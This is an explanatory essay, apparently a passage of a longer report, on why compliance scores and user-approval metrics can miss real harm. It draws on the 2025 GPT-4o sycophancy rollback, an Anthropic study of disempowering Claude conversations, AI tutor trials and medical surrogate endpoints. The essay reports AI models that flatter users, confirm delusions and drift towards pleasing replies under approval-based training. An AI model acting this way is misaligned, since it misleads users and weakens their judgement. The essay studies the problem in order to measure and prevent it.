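OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. User feedback had helped cause the fault, but it also helped expose it. One likely reason is that a thumbs-up records only whether someone liked a reply, while a person who complains in words can say that the replies have become too flattering.

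OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems of personality, reliability, hallucination or deception block a launch. It also planned an optional early test phase for volunteers, better user trials, and release notes that list known limitations. Its most relevant promise here was to block a launch based on expert judgement even when the metrics looked good. OpenAI also said it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight when it uses feedback. That should help with advice people come to regret, but it still measures whether people are satisfied.

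### Wrong weights or a missing rule?

OpenAI's explanation closely matches what earlier sections called misweighting. The model still had to be correct, helpful and safe, but approval now counted for more relative to those goals.

An invented example shows how changes that are harmless separately could be harmful together. Suppose someone asks ChatGPT about a risky business plan. A candid reply scores 0.8 on the main reward signal and 0.5 on approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has a weight of *w* and the main signal has the rest, the candid reply scores 0.8 − 0.3*w* overall and the flattering one scores 0.6 + 0.3*w*. The candid reply scores higher as long as *w* is below one-third. If *w* starts at 10% and each of two changes adds 15 percentage points, either change alone brings it to 25%. The model stays candid, so testing the changes separately would reveal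 no problem. Both changes together bring *w* to 40%, and the model starts to flatter.

A simpler explanation is that OpenAI lacked one rule. The tests that could block a release mainly covered help to malicious users, and none covered sycophancy. OpenAI might well have stopped the update if one had, and adding such a test was one of its first remedies.

The Model Spec already explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but OpenAI had no test to enforce it. The case is therefore partly one of undetected rule-breaking, like the overdue inspections at BP's refineries. How far depends on whether "discouraged" counts as a rule, since many single replies don't clearly meet or break it. For example, warm encouragement is right for someone nervous about a first job interview, but not for someone about to stop taking their medicine. A tester can still estimate how often a model flatters users across a set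 of prompts and impose a limit. A model with the wrong weights would then tend to stay just within that limit, and might still encourage impulsive decisions in ways the prompts didn't cover.

Wrong weights probably explain why the model changed, and the missing test helps explain why OpenAI released it. The evidence for the weights is OpenAI's early assessment that the changes "may have played a part". Restoring the old version removed all the changes at once, so it could not show which mattered. OpenAI could find out by retraining the model without the thumbs signal and keeping everything else the same.

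### Advice that people like and may regret

An Anthropic study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), looked for related problems in 1.5 million claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. It examined how often an AI assistant might weaken a person's independent judgement, which it calls *situational disempowerment*. A person is disempowered in this sense to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

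The researchers could seldom tell from a transcript what someone values, so they mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each relevant conversation on three scales, each from none to severe.

| Scale | Example of a severe case | Share of conversations rated severe |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The assistant confirms a delusion about a government plot | 0.076% |
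| Distorted value judgements | The user trusts only the assistant's ethical guidance | Between 0.01% and 0.076% |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | Between 0.01% and 0.076% |

The 0.076% is about one conversation in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations. Moderate cases are more common, and their frequency depends heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential on at least one scale, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

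The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, because a conversation with the potential for harm can still turn out well. Someone who asks for help wording a difficult message, and sends what the assistant wrote, may be very glad they did. The researchers found signs that people had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that people had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some people had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Others had sent messages the assistant drafted and regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". These rates are probably too low, because most people who regret a message have no reason to go back and tell the chatbot.

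Flattery was again part of the problem. In conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs, the assistant most often went wrong by agreeing too readily with the user, and it rarely made things up.

#### What a thumbs-up measures

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 user-rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-ups than average on all three scales.

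In conversations with signs of actual harm, people who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave more thumbs-ups than average, while those who had acted or judged against their own values gave far fewer. The low ratings in the second group are partly due to the method, because the researchers often identified these cases by expressions of regret. But the difference also makes sense because people can rate only what they have noticed, and someone who has just come to believe in a conspiracy doesn't know that the belief is false.

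An average approval rate can also hide rare problems. Even if everyone in a conversation with severe potential for distorted beliefs had pressed thumbs-down, the overall approval rate would have fallen by at most 0.076 percentage points. If about 80% of ratings are normally positive, a company would need over four million ratings for each of two versions to have a good chance of detecting a difference that small. A trial with few users, like OpenAI's, could not reliably detect it.

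Approval still has some use as a measure. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Approval seems to be a reasonable proxy for benefit when people can soon check the result themselves, as with an answer to a coding question, but it is a poor one for advice about a marriage or an illness, where they may never find out what better advice would have done.

People may also have given high ratings because they wanted clear answers, and many may have been right to be pleased with them. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings could reflect a lasting desire to defer. They also can't tell how the same people would have rated a more careful reply, and each rating in their analysis applied to a whole conversation rather than a single message.

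The researchers also tested a link between ratings and training called a *preference model*, which predicts which replies people will prefer. Developers use its predictions as a reward signal. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 draft 3,600 test conversations, kept the 360 most likely to lead an assistant to take over someone's judgement, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each. They then used one of Anthropic's preference models to pick the best reply from larger and larger sets. The share of disempowering replies hardly changed as the sets grew. This is a better result than the raw thumbs ratings would suggest, but the share would have fallen if the preference model had favoured replies that protect people's judgement.

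#### How far to trust the rates

The percentages depend on an AI model's ratings. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of those ratings fell within one level of a human's, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. A program that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of the human's rating for every conversation the human had not rated severe. Severe cases are also so rare that even a low rate of false alarms matters. If the model wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the 0.076%. The researchers warn against reading the rates as precise.

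In the rated conversations, the potential for disempowerment rose during 2025, with a sharp increase around June. The timing roughly matches the release of two new Claude models, but the rise was gradual, and the people who gave ratings may have changed. For example, as models make fewer obvious mistakes, people have fewer to complain about, and personal conversations make up a larger share of the rated ones.

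A larger gap in the evidence is that nobody knows what these people would have done without Claude. Some would have asked a friend who also flattered them. Randomised trials can help fill this gap, and Sharma and colleagues cite several. In one, people who talked to a sycophantic AI model about a personal conflict became less willing to repair the relationship. In two others, sustained use of AI models had no clear long-term benefit for well-being, but this is not evidence of harm.

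### Two trials of AI tutors

Education offers better outcome measures, because schools test what students have learned. Two randomised trials published in 2026 reached opposite results.

The University of Maryland had built a study assistant on GPT-4o that drew on each course's materials. Barshay (2026) reports in *Same researcher, opposite results* that the provost asked for a study before offering it to all 40,000 students. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, including the provost, describes the trial, which ran in autumn 2025.

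In the other trial, maths teachers in 12 schools in Sierra Leone used Guided Learning, a tutoring feature of Google's Gemini, in half of their lessons for eight weeks (Google and Fab AI, *Teaching with Gemini*, 2026). Ghahramani announced the results in June in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (2026).

| | Maryland | Sierra Leone |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 2,379 undergraduates | 1,763, aged 13 or over |
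| Unit assigned at random | 30 instructors | 48 classrooms |
| Use of the tutor | About 15% tried it at least once | 69% used it for at least 12 hours |
| Style of the tutor | Direct answers by default | Mostly guiding questions |
| Outcome measure | Final course grade | Separate maths test |
| Effect, in standard deviations | −0.37 | +0.26 |

A student in the middle of the class would drop to about the 36th percentile after a fall of 0.37 standard deviations, and would rise to the 60th with the gain in Sierra Leone.

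#### Did the Maryland tutor lower grades?

The −0.37 estimate in the October 2026 working paper *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* comes from comparing sections of the same course. The estimate across all courses, which the abstract leaves out, was −0.29, with weaker statistical support (P < 0.10). Participation in online course activities fell by 0.90 standard deviations. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students who were the first in their family to go to university.

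But only 15% of students used the tutor. Bartanen (2026), an education professor, points out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that about 40% of these students had only one session. If the whole effect came from the students who used the tutor, their grades would have had to fall by about 2.5 standard deviations, enough to move an average student into the bottom 1% of the class. Bartanen concludes that many of the original paper's main claims are unsupported or wrong.

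That seems right for the claim that using the tutor lowered grades. Access to the tutor could still have affected grades in another way, for instance if instructors answered fewer questions because they expected the tutor to answer them. The lower grades could also be due to chance. The trial had thousands of students but only 30 instructors, who differ in how strictly they grade and how many online activities they set. A few strict graders in the tutor group could have lowered its average considerably.

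Course grades are also an imperfect measure of learning. *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation* (Chirikov, 2026) argues that AI tools make grades less informative because the tools can do the graded work. Liu and colleagues cite experiments in which general-purpose AI improved students' work while they used it but made them do worse on their own afterwards. An evaluation based only on the assisted work would have missed this decline.

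Whatever caused the drop, the university was still holding off on a wider release in October, according to Palmer (2026) in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*. Maryland looked at an outcome before any wider release, whereas OpenAI had released its update despite its testers' doubts.

#### Why the Sierra Leone result is stronger, and what it leaves open

In Sierra Leone, an outside firm wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which classes had used Gemini. Most students used the tutor a lot, so it is a plausible cause of the gain. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49. Students who started one standard deviation above the average gained roughly 0.45, while those who started one below it gained about 0.06. A school that cared most about pupils who had fallen behind might reasonably be disappointed.

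The Maryland and Sierra Leone trials don't establish that tutors should ask questions instead of giving answers. Only two Maryland instructors ended the term with their tutor in the mode that guides students towards an answer, whereas in Sierra Leone 76.4% of Gemini's messages asked guiding questions and only 2.1% gave the solution. But the trials also differed in the students' age, the subject, the amount of use and the teacher's role. Google and Fab AI themselves say the teachers' work was as essential as Gemini.

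Neither trial establishes a gap between compliance and outcomes, because we don't know how well each tutor followed its rules. The Maryland tutor would be a clear case if it followed its rules very well and did lower grades. If it often gave wrong answers or ignored the instructors' settings, it would be an ordinary faulty product. The 2.1% figure from Sierra Leone would be a compliance score if Gemini had a rule against giving solutions, and in that case both the score and the outcome were good. However, Google used another of its own models to classify the messages, and because students shared tablets, nobody could link a student's conversations to their test results.

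### Which cases show a gap?

In the table below, "gap shown" would require a good compliance record and a measurement showing that users ended up worse off. "Gap plausible" means a product scored well and there is some evidence that it harmed people, but no measured comparison. "Outcome only" means researchers measured results but had no compliance record to compare them with.

| Case | Score or check | What happened to people | Grade |
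|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Passed OpenAI's release checks | Harmful replies, effects not measured | Gap plausible |
| Claude conversations, 2025 | High user approval | Signs of harm in a small share, no comparison group | Gap plausible, for approval only |
| Maryland tutor, 2025 | No compliance record | Lower grades, cause disputed | Outcome only |
| Gemini in Sierra Leone, 2025 | Few direct solutions | Higher maths scores | Outcome only |
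| Khanmigo in American schools | 96% of students tried it | Small gains in maths | Outcome only |
| AI assistant for teachers | No compliance record | Less motivated students | Outcome only |
| Instructor-designed AI, 19 universities | No change in satisfaction | More learning | Outcome only |

The grade for GPT-4o is debatable. OpenAI agreed that the update was worse and withdrew it, which is proof enough for many purposes. This shows that the model's replies got worse, but we don't know how many people then made a bad decision or felt worse. The Claude study provides some evidence of effects on people, but it has no compliance record for the same conversations, and user approval is not a compliance score.

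The last three cases are also randomised trials, and in two of them a convenient figure would have misled anyone who relied on it. *One Click Away* tested Khanmigo, an AI tutor built into the Khan Academy practice website. Although 96% of students tried it, the typical student wrote to it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. The gains, about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, resembled those from Khan Academy without AI, so the 96% figure, though accurate, was almost no guide to how much students learned.

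*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) found the reverse. In a trial with 7,200 students, AI tools that instructors designed improved students' learning but did not change their satisfaction or course activity. A university that judged the tools by student satisfaction would have concluded that they had no effect.

Whether an AI assistant for teachers made outcomes worse in one trial depends on whether we count outcomes for teachers or for students. FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds* reports that students felt less motivated when their teachers had the assistant, and that the students of weaker teachers also scored lower on standardised final exams. Barshay (2026) covers what appears to be the same trial in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*. A survey of the assistant's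 users would have reached only the teachers, who had reason to be pleased with it.

This list of seven is incomplete, and companies hold most of the evidence that could add to it. A developer knows how its model did on every release test and can see how people use it afterwards, but outsiders rarely get both kinds of information. However, one research project, *StudentBench* (2026), had experts compare AI tutors' lesson plans and also measured how much students learned from the same tutors for the GRE, an American test for admission to graduate school. Students learned about as much from AI tutors as from human ones. Researchers can use data like these to check whether the tutors that experts rate highly also teach best.

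## How can one test whether a compliance score still tracks outcomes?

Medical researchers have long had to check easy measurements against the outcomes they stand for. A trial that measures deaths can take years, so doctors often judge a drug by a surrogate, such as blood pressure or tumour size. In the late 1980s, a trial of heart drugs showed that a treatment can improve a surrogate while killing some of the patients who take it.

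### The drugs that passed

After a heart attack, many patients have extra, irregular heartbeats, and those patients are more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs could suppress the extra beats, but nobody knew whether suppressing them saved lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether it did.

According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), doctors first tried up to three drugs on 2,309 patients who had at least six extra heartbeats an hour and few or no symptoms. A drug suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them (75%). Only these patients entered the main trial and were randomly assigned to continue the drug or take a placebo, so both groups had already passed the surrogate test.

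Journal Watch (1991), a digest of medical research, gives the final totals for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, after an average of ten months.

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart deaths | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The researchers stopped this part of the trial early. Fainting, heart failure and further heart attacks were about equally common in both groups, so a safety check based on those problems would not have revealed the danger either.

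The CAST result applies to people like those in the trial. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later extended the result to heart conditions the trial had not studied. A finding that a surrogate fails should be generalized as carefully as a finding that it works.

### Prentice's criteria

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition. A measurement is a surrogate for an outcome only if a test of whether the treatment affects the measurement is also a valid test of whether it affects the outcome. The statistician Geert Molenberghs and a co-author later put Prentice's criteria as four conditions. For a compliance score, the "treatment" is a change to the product, and the conditions become:

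1. The change affects the outcome.
2. The change affects the score.
3. The score predicts the outcome.
4. Among people with the same score, the outcome does not depend on which version of the product they had.

The fourth condition is the hardest to meet. It fails whenever a change affects people in a way the score doesn't capture. In CAST, the drugs suppressed extra heartbeats but presumably caused harm in some other way, which the researchers could not identify.

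The invented customer-service assistant's compliance score stayed at 99.6% while the share of problems it solved fell from 72% to 61%. Suppose the company had instead assigned customers at random to two versions of the assistant and got the same figures. The score would fail the second condition, because it was the same for both versions, and the fourth, because customers did worse with one version despite the equal scores. Misweighting will usually leave the score unchanged while outcomes get worse, because it breaks no rule.

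Prentice stressed that a surrogate is valid only for particular treatments. Blood pressure may be a good surrogate for heart disease when doctors compare drugs that lower blood pressure, but it is unlikely to be one when they compare drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, prevalence could be a reasonable surrogate for judging a better nudity filter, which affects users mainly through the forbidden posts they see, but it would be useless for judging a change to night-time notifications. So a company can't validate a compliance score once and apply it to everything it launches.

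### Why correlation is not enough

A measurement can predict outcomes well for individuals and still be a poor guide to whether a change will help. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from breast cancer. Across 12 trials with 11,955 patients who took drugs before surgery, those found to have no remaining tumour at surgery relapsed or died at less than half the rate of the others. But drugs that cleared more tumours did not reliably prevent more relapses. A drug's effect on tumours explained only 3% of the variation between trials in its effect on relapse and death (confidence interval 0 to 25%).

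One possible reason is a bypass like the one in CAST. Another is that patients with milder disease do well on both measures, whatever drug they take. Similarly, customers with easy questions probably get conversations that both follow the rules and are useful, which would produce a correlation even if the rules helped no one.

People also react to the surrogate. Doctors may treat a patient more aggressively after finding remaining cancer, which narrows the difference in outcomes between patients with and without it. The same problem would arise if a company handed customers to a human agent whenever a check failed, and conversations with breaches might even end better than those without.

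A surrogate can also stop working. Across ten trials in advanced colorectal cancer, a treatment's effect on how long patients lived without their disease getting worse explained 98% of the variation in its effect on overall survival. In a later analysis of 22 trials, it explained 46%. Buyse and colleagues link the drop to the growing number of treatments available after the disease progresses.

In the most extreme case, the *surrogate paradox*, a treatment improves the surrogate on average, a better surrogate improves the outcome on average, and the treatment still makes the outcome worse. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) points out that even a strong positive correlation between surrogate and outcome does not rule this out. Suppose a new filter shows 90 light users one fewer insulting post a week each but shows ten heavy users five more each.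 The weekly total falls by 40 posts. If each post makes a light user lose one minute of sleep and a heavy user lose 30, the light users gain 90 minutes in total and the heavy users lose 1,500, so people sleep less overall even though they see fewer insulting posts.

*On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) describes a version of the paradox in which a treatment harms some individuals even though it makes nobody's surrogate worse and a better surrogate harms nobody. Statisticians have since derived conditions that rule out the paradox, and *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists several that researchers can check against data.

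A platform with many past experiments can make the comparison that Buyse and colleagues recommend. It calculates how much the change in each experiment moved the score and the outcome, then checks across experiments whether the effect on the score predicts the effect on the outcome. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evaluating for the Long Term* that this comparison can mislead. If one group happens to contain more contented users, both its score and its outcome will look better, so even experiments that change nothing will show a strong relationship. One solution is to split the users in each experiment into two random halves, and take the score from one half and the outcome from the other.

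### Randomised trials

Testing the score requires some trials that measured the outcome itself. A randomised trial assigns a change to some participants at random, so a difference between the groups that is too large to be luck must come from the change.

Online platforms with over ten million monthly users already run at least 10,000 experiments a year, according to Sigerson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most experiments last two weeks or less, which is usually long enough to show the direction of an effect. In an analysis of 200 tests at Netflix, the launch decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of cases.

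The exceptions include changes to the quality of content. Facebook once removed some quality controls from the ranking of posts for a random group of users. The controls on clickbait and on pages that exist to show advertisements made the most difference. After one month these users saw about 0.4% more posts than other users, but after two years they were less active. The workshop's participants thought such reversals were rare but acknowledged that systematic evidence is scarce. Platforms tend to stop experiments that go badly, so the long ones are not a representative sample.

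These findings show how much people use a platform, not whether it benefits them. A trial that measures only use could miss lost sleep even if it ran for ten years. Trials also tend to miss people who rarely open the app, and a trial that compares readers' feeds does not measure how the change affects the people who write the posts.

Outsiders can run some trials without a platform's help. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), researchers reordered posts on Facebook, Reddit and X through a browser extension and put survey questions in people's feeds. Such an extension doesn't work in the phone apps where many people do most of their scrolling, and its users are volunteers.

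### What Instagram's holdout group revealed

A *holdout group* is a set of randomly chosen users who don't receive a change, so that a company can compare them with everyone else for months or years. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that platforms use these groups to judge a team's work over six to 12 months. In one 2020 comparison, Instagram found that recent changes had made bullying less severe, according to users, but no less common, so a count of bullied users would not have shown the improvement.

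The BEEF survey of summer 2021 compared ordinary users with a holdout group that had not received the changes Instagram's well-being teams made in the first half of that year. Three differences were statistically significant:

- Fewer ordinary users had recently seen violent or disturbing images that bothered them.
- Fewer had recently had difficulty posting a picture or video.
- More had recently had concerns about how Instagram might use their data.

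The first two differences are improvements, but the third is a decline in trust over privacy. If Instagram had combined all the answers into one average, the gains could have hidden that decline. With up to 22 questions, about one difference would appear significant by chance at the usual 5% level, but all three remained significant after the researchers corrected for this.

The comparison doesn't show which change raised privacy concerns, or why, because the holdout group missed many changes at once. Those changes all came from the well-being teams, so the comparison measured the effect of Instagram's safety work rather than the effect of Instagram as a whole.

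A more serious weakness is that Instagram asked only ordinary users about issues that no well-being team was working on, so it had no control group for those issues. This saved money and was reasonable for a team that wanted to measure its own progress. But if work on one goal draws effort away from another, the damage will appear in the issues that nobody is working on. A company that wants to detect misweighting should ask both groups at least some of those questions.

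### How many people does a comparison need?

Instagram sized its survey to detect a difference of one percentage point between the groups. A common rule of thumb gives the number of people needed in each group:

*n* ≈ 16*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²

Here *p* is the share of people who normally have the experience and *d* is the smallest change worth detecting, both as fractions. The factor of 16 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of that size, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed. Instagram's revised figure for unwanted sexual advances towards its youngest users was 13%. To detect a change of one percentage point from that rate, *n* is 16 × 0.13 × 0.87 / 0.01², or about 18,000.

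| Base rate | Change to detect | People in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 3 points | 2,000 |
| 13% | 1 point | 18,100 |
| 13% | 0.5 points | 72,400 |
| 1% | 0.1 points | 158,000 |
| 0.076% | 0.0076 points | 2.1 million |

Detecting a change half as large takes four times as many people. The last row shows how many are needed to detect a 10% rise or fall in a harm as rare as the severely distorted beliefs in the Claude study. Surveys are poorly suited to harms that rare, for the same reason that one can learn little about deaths from crash rates.

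A survey can need more respondents than the table suggests. Each BEEF respondent answered on only five of the 22 issues. If Instagram asked about each issue equally often, it would have needed about 80,000 respondents per group to get 18,100 answers on one issue. To detect a one-point change among 13- to 15-year-olds, it would have needed that many respondents per group in that age range. A platform with hundreds of millions of users can manage this, but a school or a small company usually can't, so it should look for larger effects or ask fewer questions.

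### Surveys and follow-up

A survey of a random sample can reach people who never complain and cover harms that no rule defines. Settings and buttons are a poor substitute because few people use them. According to an internal Meta document that Cunningham and colleagues cite, only 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to opt in, while 35% kept them hidden when that was the default.

Narrow survey questions detect changes better than broad ones. Hiding like counts on Instagram reduced by 2% the share of users who reported comparing themselves unfavourably with others, but had no measurable effect on their general well-being. Large changes to the ranking of posts typically move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations, and detecting an effect of 0.05 takes about 6,400 people per group (16/0.05²). A smaller survey that finds no effect is therefore weak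 evidence that there was none. Wording also matters, because people answer differently when asked whether a post makes them angry than when asked whether it would make people angry.

Surveys usually describe groups, so to learn how a particular decision turned out, a company has to follow individual cases. It could draw 400 closed conversations at random and ask those customers a week later whether the answer worked. If the true success rate were 72%, the result would be accurate to within about four percentage points. Follow-up is the only method here that links a specific reply, with its compliance record, to its outcome. It doesn't show what would have happened with a different reply unless the company also follows customers who got one. It also misses customers who don't answer, probably including those who have given up on the company.

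### Reviewing the cases that passed

Most checks focus on suspected violations or on the arithmetic. Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022), published with a report by the accountants Ernst & Young, covers how Meta calculated its enforcement figures for the last quarter of 2021. An audit like this can catch a wrong percentage, but it is not designed to find permitted posts that made people miserable.

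Misweighting is in the cases that passed, so somebody has to read those. A company can do this as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of cases in which the system broke no rule.
2. Add some cases from an earlier version or a holdout group, and a few with known breaches.
3. Remove the scores, dates and version labels, so that the reviewers are *blind* to them.
4. Have at least two experts separately rate how well each case served the person, on a written scale.
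5. Compare the versions, and report how often the experts agreed.

Blinding matters because reviewers who know a case passed tend to look for reasons it deserved to. The earlier cases provide a comparison, without which a rating of 3.4 out of 5 means little.

A small sample can be enough when the problem is common. In the invented example, at least 25% of clean conversations (those with no rule breach) in the first quarter and 36% in the second left the customer without an answer. If those were the true shares, and the experts could recognise an unsolved problem, reviewing about 260 clean conversations from each quarter would give an 80% chance of detecting the rise. Reading only the conversations with a breach would reveal none of these cases, because they all occurred in clean conversations.

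When OpenAI evaluated its GPT-4o update, the metrics were favourable and the only contrary evidence was its testers' unease. If the testers had rated a few hundred replies from the old and new versions for candour, without knowing which version wrote each reply, OpenAI could have compared those scores with the thumbs-up ratings.

Reviewing the quality of popular posts can reveal problems that a compliance score misses. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Integrity Institute analysis of the 20 most-viewed posts and links that Facebook published for each period of 2021 and 2022. Between 60% and 80% of the posts failed basic quality checks, for instance because the account was anonymous or the content was copied. The reviewers weren't blinded, and a few posts may have broken Facebook's rules, but most of these problems would not affect prevalence, Facebook's measure of how often users see rule-breaking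 content.

Expert review also has limits. Reviewers can judge only what is in the record, so they would not learn that a teenager read the messages at three in the morning. They may approve each of 50 kind replies and miss that the person has stopped talking to anyone else. Experts may also value different things from the people the company serves. The company can check the experts' ratings by following up on some of the reviewed cases to see whether the conversations rated highly were the ones that helped.

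Testing for rare harms requires more than a simple random sample, because even if 300 random cases contain no serious failure, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. A company can use software to pick out suspicious cases and send more of those to the experts, as long as it also includes a random selection of the rest. Otherwise the experts will find only the kinds of failure the software can already detect.

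*Incident reports*, such as complaints, accident records and news stories, are the best source for severe or unfamiliar harms because they can include problems nobody thought to ask about. But they can't reliably show how common a harm is. Facebook found in 2022 that people used negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones, and some people report posts to silence an opponent. Incident reports are most useful for deciding what the next survey or review should look for.

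### Harm to a few heavy users

Each of these methods can miss a harm that falls on a small group if the company looks only at the average. Cunningham and colleagues note that an average change of 1% across all users may be a 10% change for 10% of them. Suppose a change to a platform has the following effect on bad experiences per person per week.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of users | 1.0 | 0.8 | −20% |
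| Most affected 5% | 10.0 | 12.0 | +20% |
| Average | 1.45 | 1.36 | −6% |

The average improves even though the people who were already worst off now have two more bad experiences a week. A simple remedy is to report the average for the most affected 5% next to the overall average. Cunningham and colleagues cite research on a change to YouTube's recommendations that was meant to reduce the "unhealthy" content seen by the most exposed 5% of users.

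This requires questions that can distinguish a bad week from a much worse one. The BEEF survey asked how often people had encountered each problem, which moved political posts from 12th to seventh among the 22 issues. But the top answer was "10+" times, which the researchers counted as ten, so the results didn't distinguish someone with 12 bad experiences from someone with 100.

Following the worst-affected 5% of users from one week to the next would show a false improvement, because people who had an exceptionally bad week will on average have a better one next, whatever the company does. A safer comparison is between the worst-affected 5% of users who got the change and the worst-affected 5% of a holdout group in the same week. Researchers can also identify heavy users by their activity before the launch and compare them across the two groups.

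Small groups also produce small samples. Among Instagram's more established creators, the share who had been bullied in the past week was 18.3 percentage points higher than among people who were not creators. Only 758 respondents were more established creators, and if Instagram asked about each issue equally often, about 170 of them answered the question on bullying. To get 18,100 answers from the heaviest 5% of users, a simple random survey would need 362,000 people. A survey that invites heavy users more often needs fewer people, but it must give each heavy user's answer less weight in the overall average.

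*PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) scores how reliable a proxy is and checks whether it points the same way in different groups of users. In simulated experiments with data from a short-video platform, early clicks led to the right launch decision in 29 of 30 cases. Yet in 68% of the comparisons for single groups, early clicks pointed the opposite way from the overall long-term result. The dataset has only 7,176 users, so some of this is probably noise. The 29 correct decisions are less impressive than they sound. Early clicks favored launching all 30 changes, and 29 were worth launching, so a company that launched every change without checking would have done as well.

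### A procedure

A company, regulator or school could combine these methods in five steps. The customer-service assistant again serves as the example.

1. **Name the goals that no rule covers.** Complaints, interviews and a first review of compliant cases will suggest most of them. Few people write such a list. Yu and colleagues recommend that every AI safety benchmark document which risks it leaves out, but found that only 72 of 210 specified the risks they covered. For the assistant, the main missing goal is to solve the customer's problem.

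2. **Choose an outcome for each goal.** The company asks 1,000 random customers a month, a week after their conversations, whether the problem is solved. It also records how many times the worst-affected 5% had to come back.

3. **Set a baseline before launch.** Several months of surveys put the normal rate at 72%. Nobody can reconstruct this figure later. The company also keeps a random tenth of its customers on the old version.

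4. **Plot each outcome beside the compliance score every month.** Each outcome needs its own line, since a combined index could hide a result like Instagram's privacy concerns.

5. **Fix in advance what divergence triggers a review.** With 1,000 answers, luck alone typically moves the monthly figure by about 1.4 points. The company decides to review the assistant whenever the solved rate falls below 69.2%, two such steps under the baseline, while the compliance score stays in its usual range.

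With this threshold, a false alarm would occur in about 2% of months, or once every three to four years. A fall to 61% would almost certainly trigger a review in the first month. A fall to 70% would have only about a 28% chance of triggering one each month, so it might go unnoticed for some time. A stricter threshold would catch the smaller fall sooner but cause more false alarms. That is worthwhile if the outcome is an injury, but probably not if it is a second phone call.

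The company has to put the threshold in writing before the launch because a disappointing figure is easy to explain away afterwards. It should also name the person who can pause the product, and that person's bonus should not depend on the launch.

A review then starts with the holdout group, the customers who still have the old version of the assistant. If the solved rate fell equally in both groups, the questions have probably become harder. If it fell only among customers with the new version, that version is the cause, and a blind review of its clean conversations is the quickest way to find out what it does differently.

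## What goes wrong when outcomes become the target?

The company in the last example uses its solved rate only to decide when to review the assistant. It could instead drop the compliance score and pay its managers, or train the assistant, to raise the solved rate. That would make the outcome the target, and Goodhart's law applies to outcomes too. After New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart surgery in the early 1990s, the rates fell, but sicker patients seem to have ended up worse off.

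### The case for keeping compliance scores

Outcomes are often known too late to reward. Annual bonuses have to be based on figures available by the end of the year, so organisations tend to reward a surrogate measure, such as whether a heart patient survives for 30 days.

Outcomes also have many causes, including luck. Suppose 100 equally skilled surgeons each operate on 100 patients a year, and every patient has a 2% risk of dying. By chance alone, about 13 surgeons will lose no patients and about five will lose five or more. A public ranking would put those five surgeons at the bottom.

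Real patients also differ in how ill they are. Statisticians correct for this with *risk adjustment*, which compares how many of a surgeon's patients died with how many would be expected to die given their ages and illnesses. The correction can use only what hospitals record, and it can be wrong. *A contemporary risk model for predicting 30-day mortality following percutaneous coronary intervention* points out that if a model underestimates the risk in the most dangerous cases, a cardiologist who accepts them may look incompetent. The cardiologist then has a reason to avoid the patients who could benefit most.

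People also disagree about which outcomes count. According to *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026), public reports on heart surgery most often use deaths in hospital or within 30 days. But patients may reasonably differ in how they value survival, quality of life and risk, and a target based on deaths does not measure whether a survivor can climb the stairs. Surveys could cover that, but Meta's objection that self-reports are unreliable would be stronger if somebody's bonus depended on the answers.

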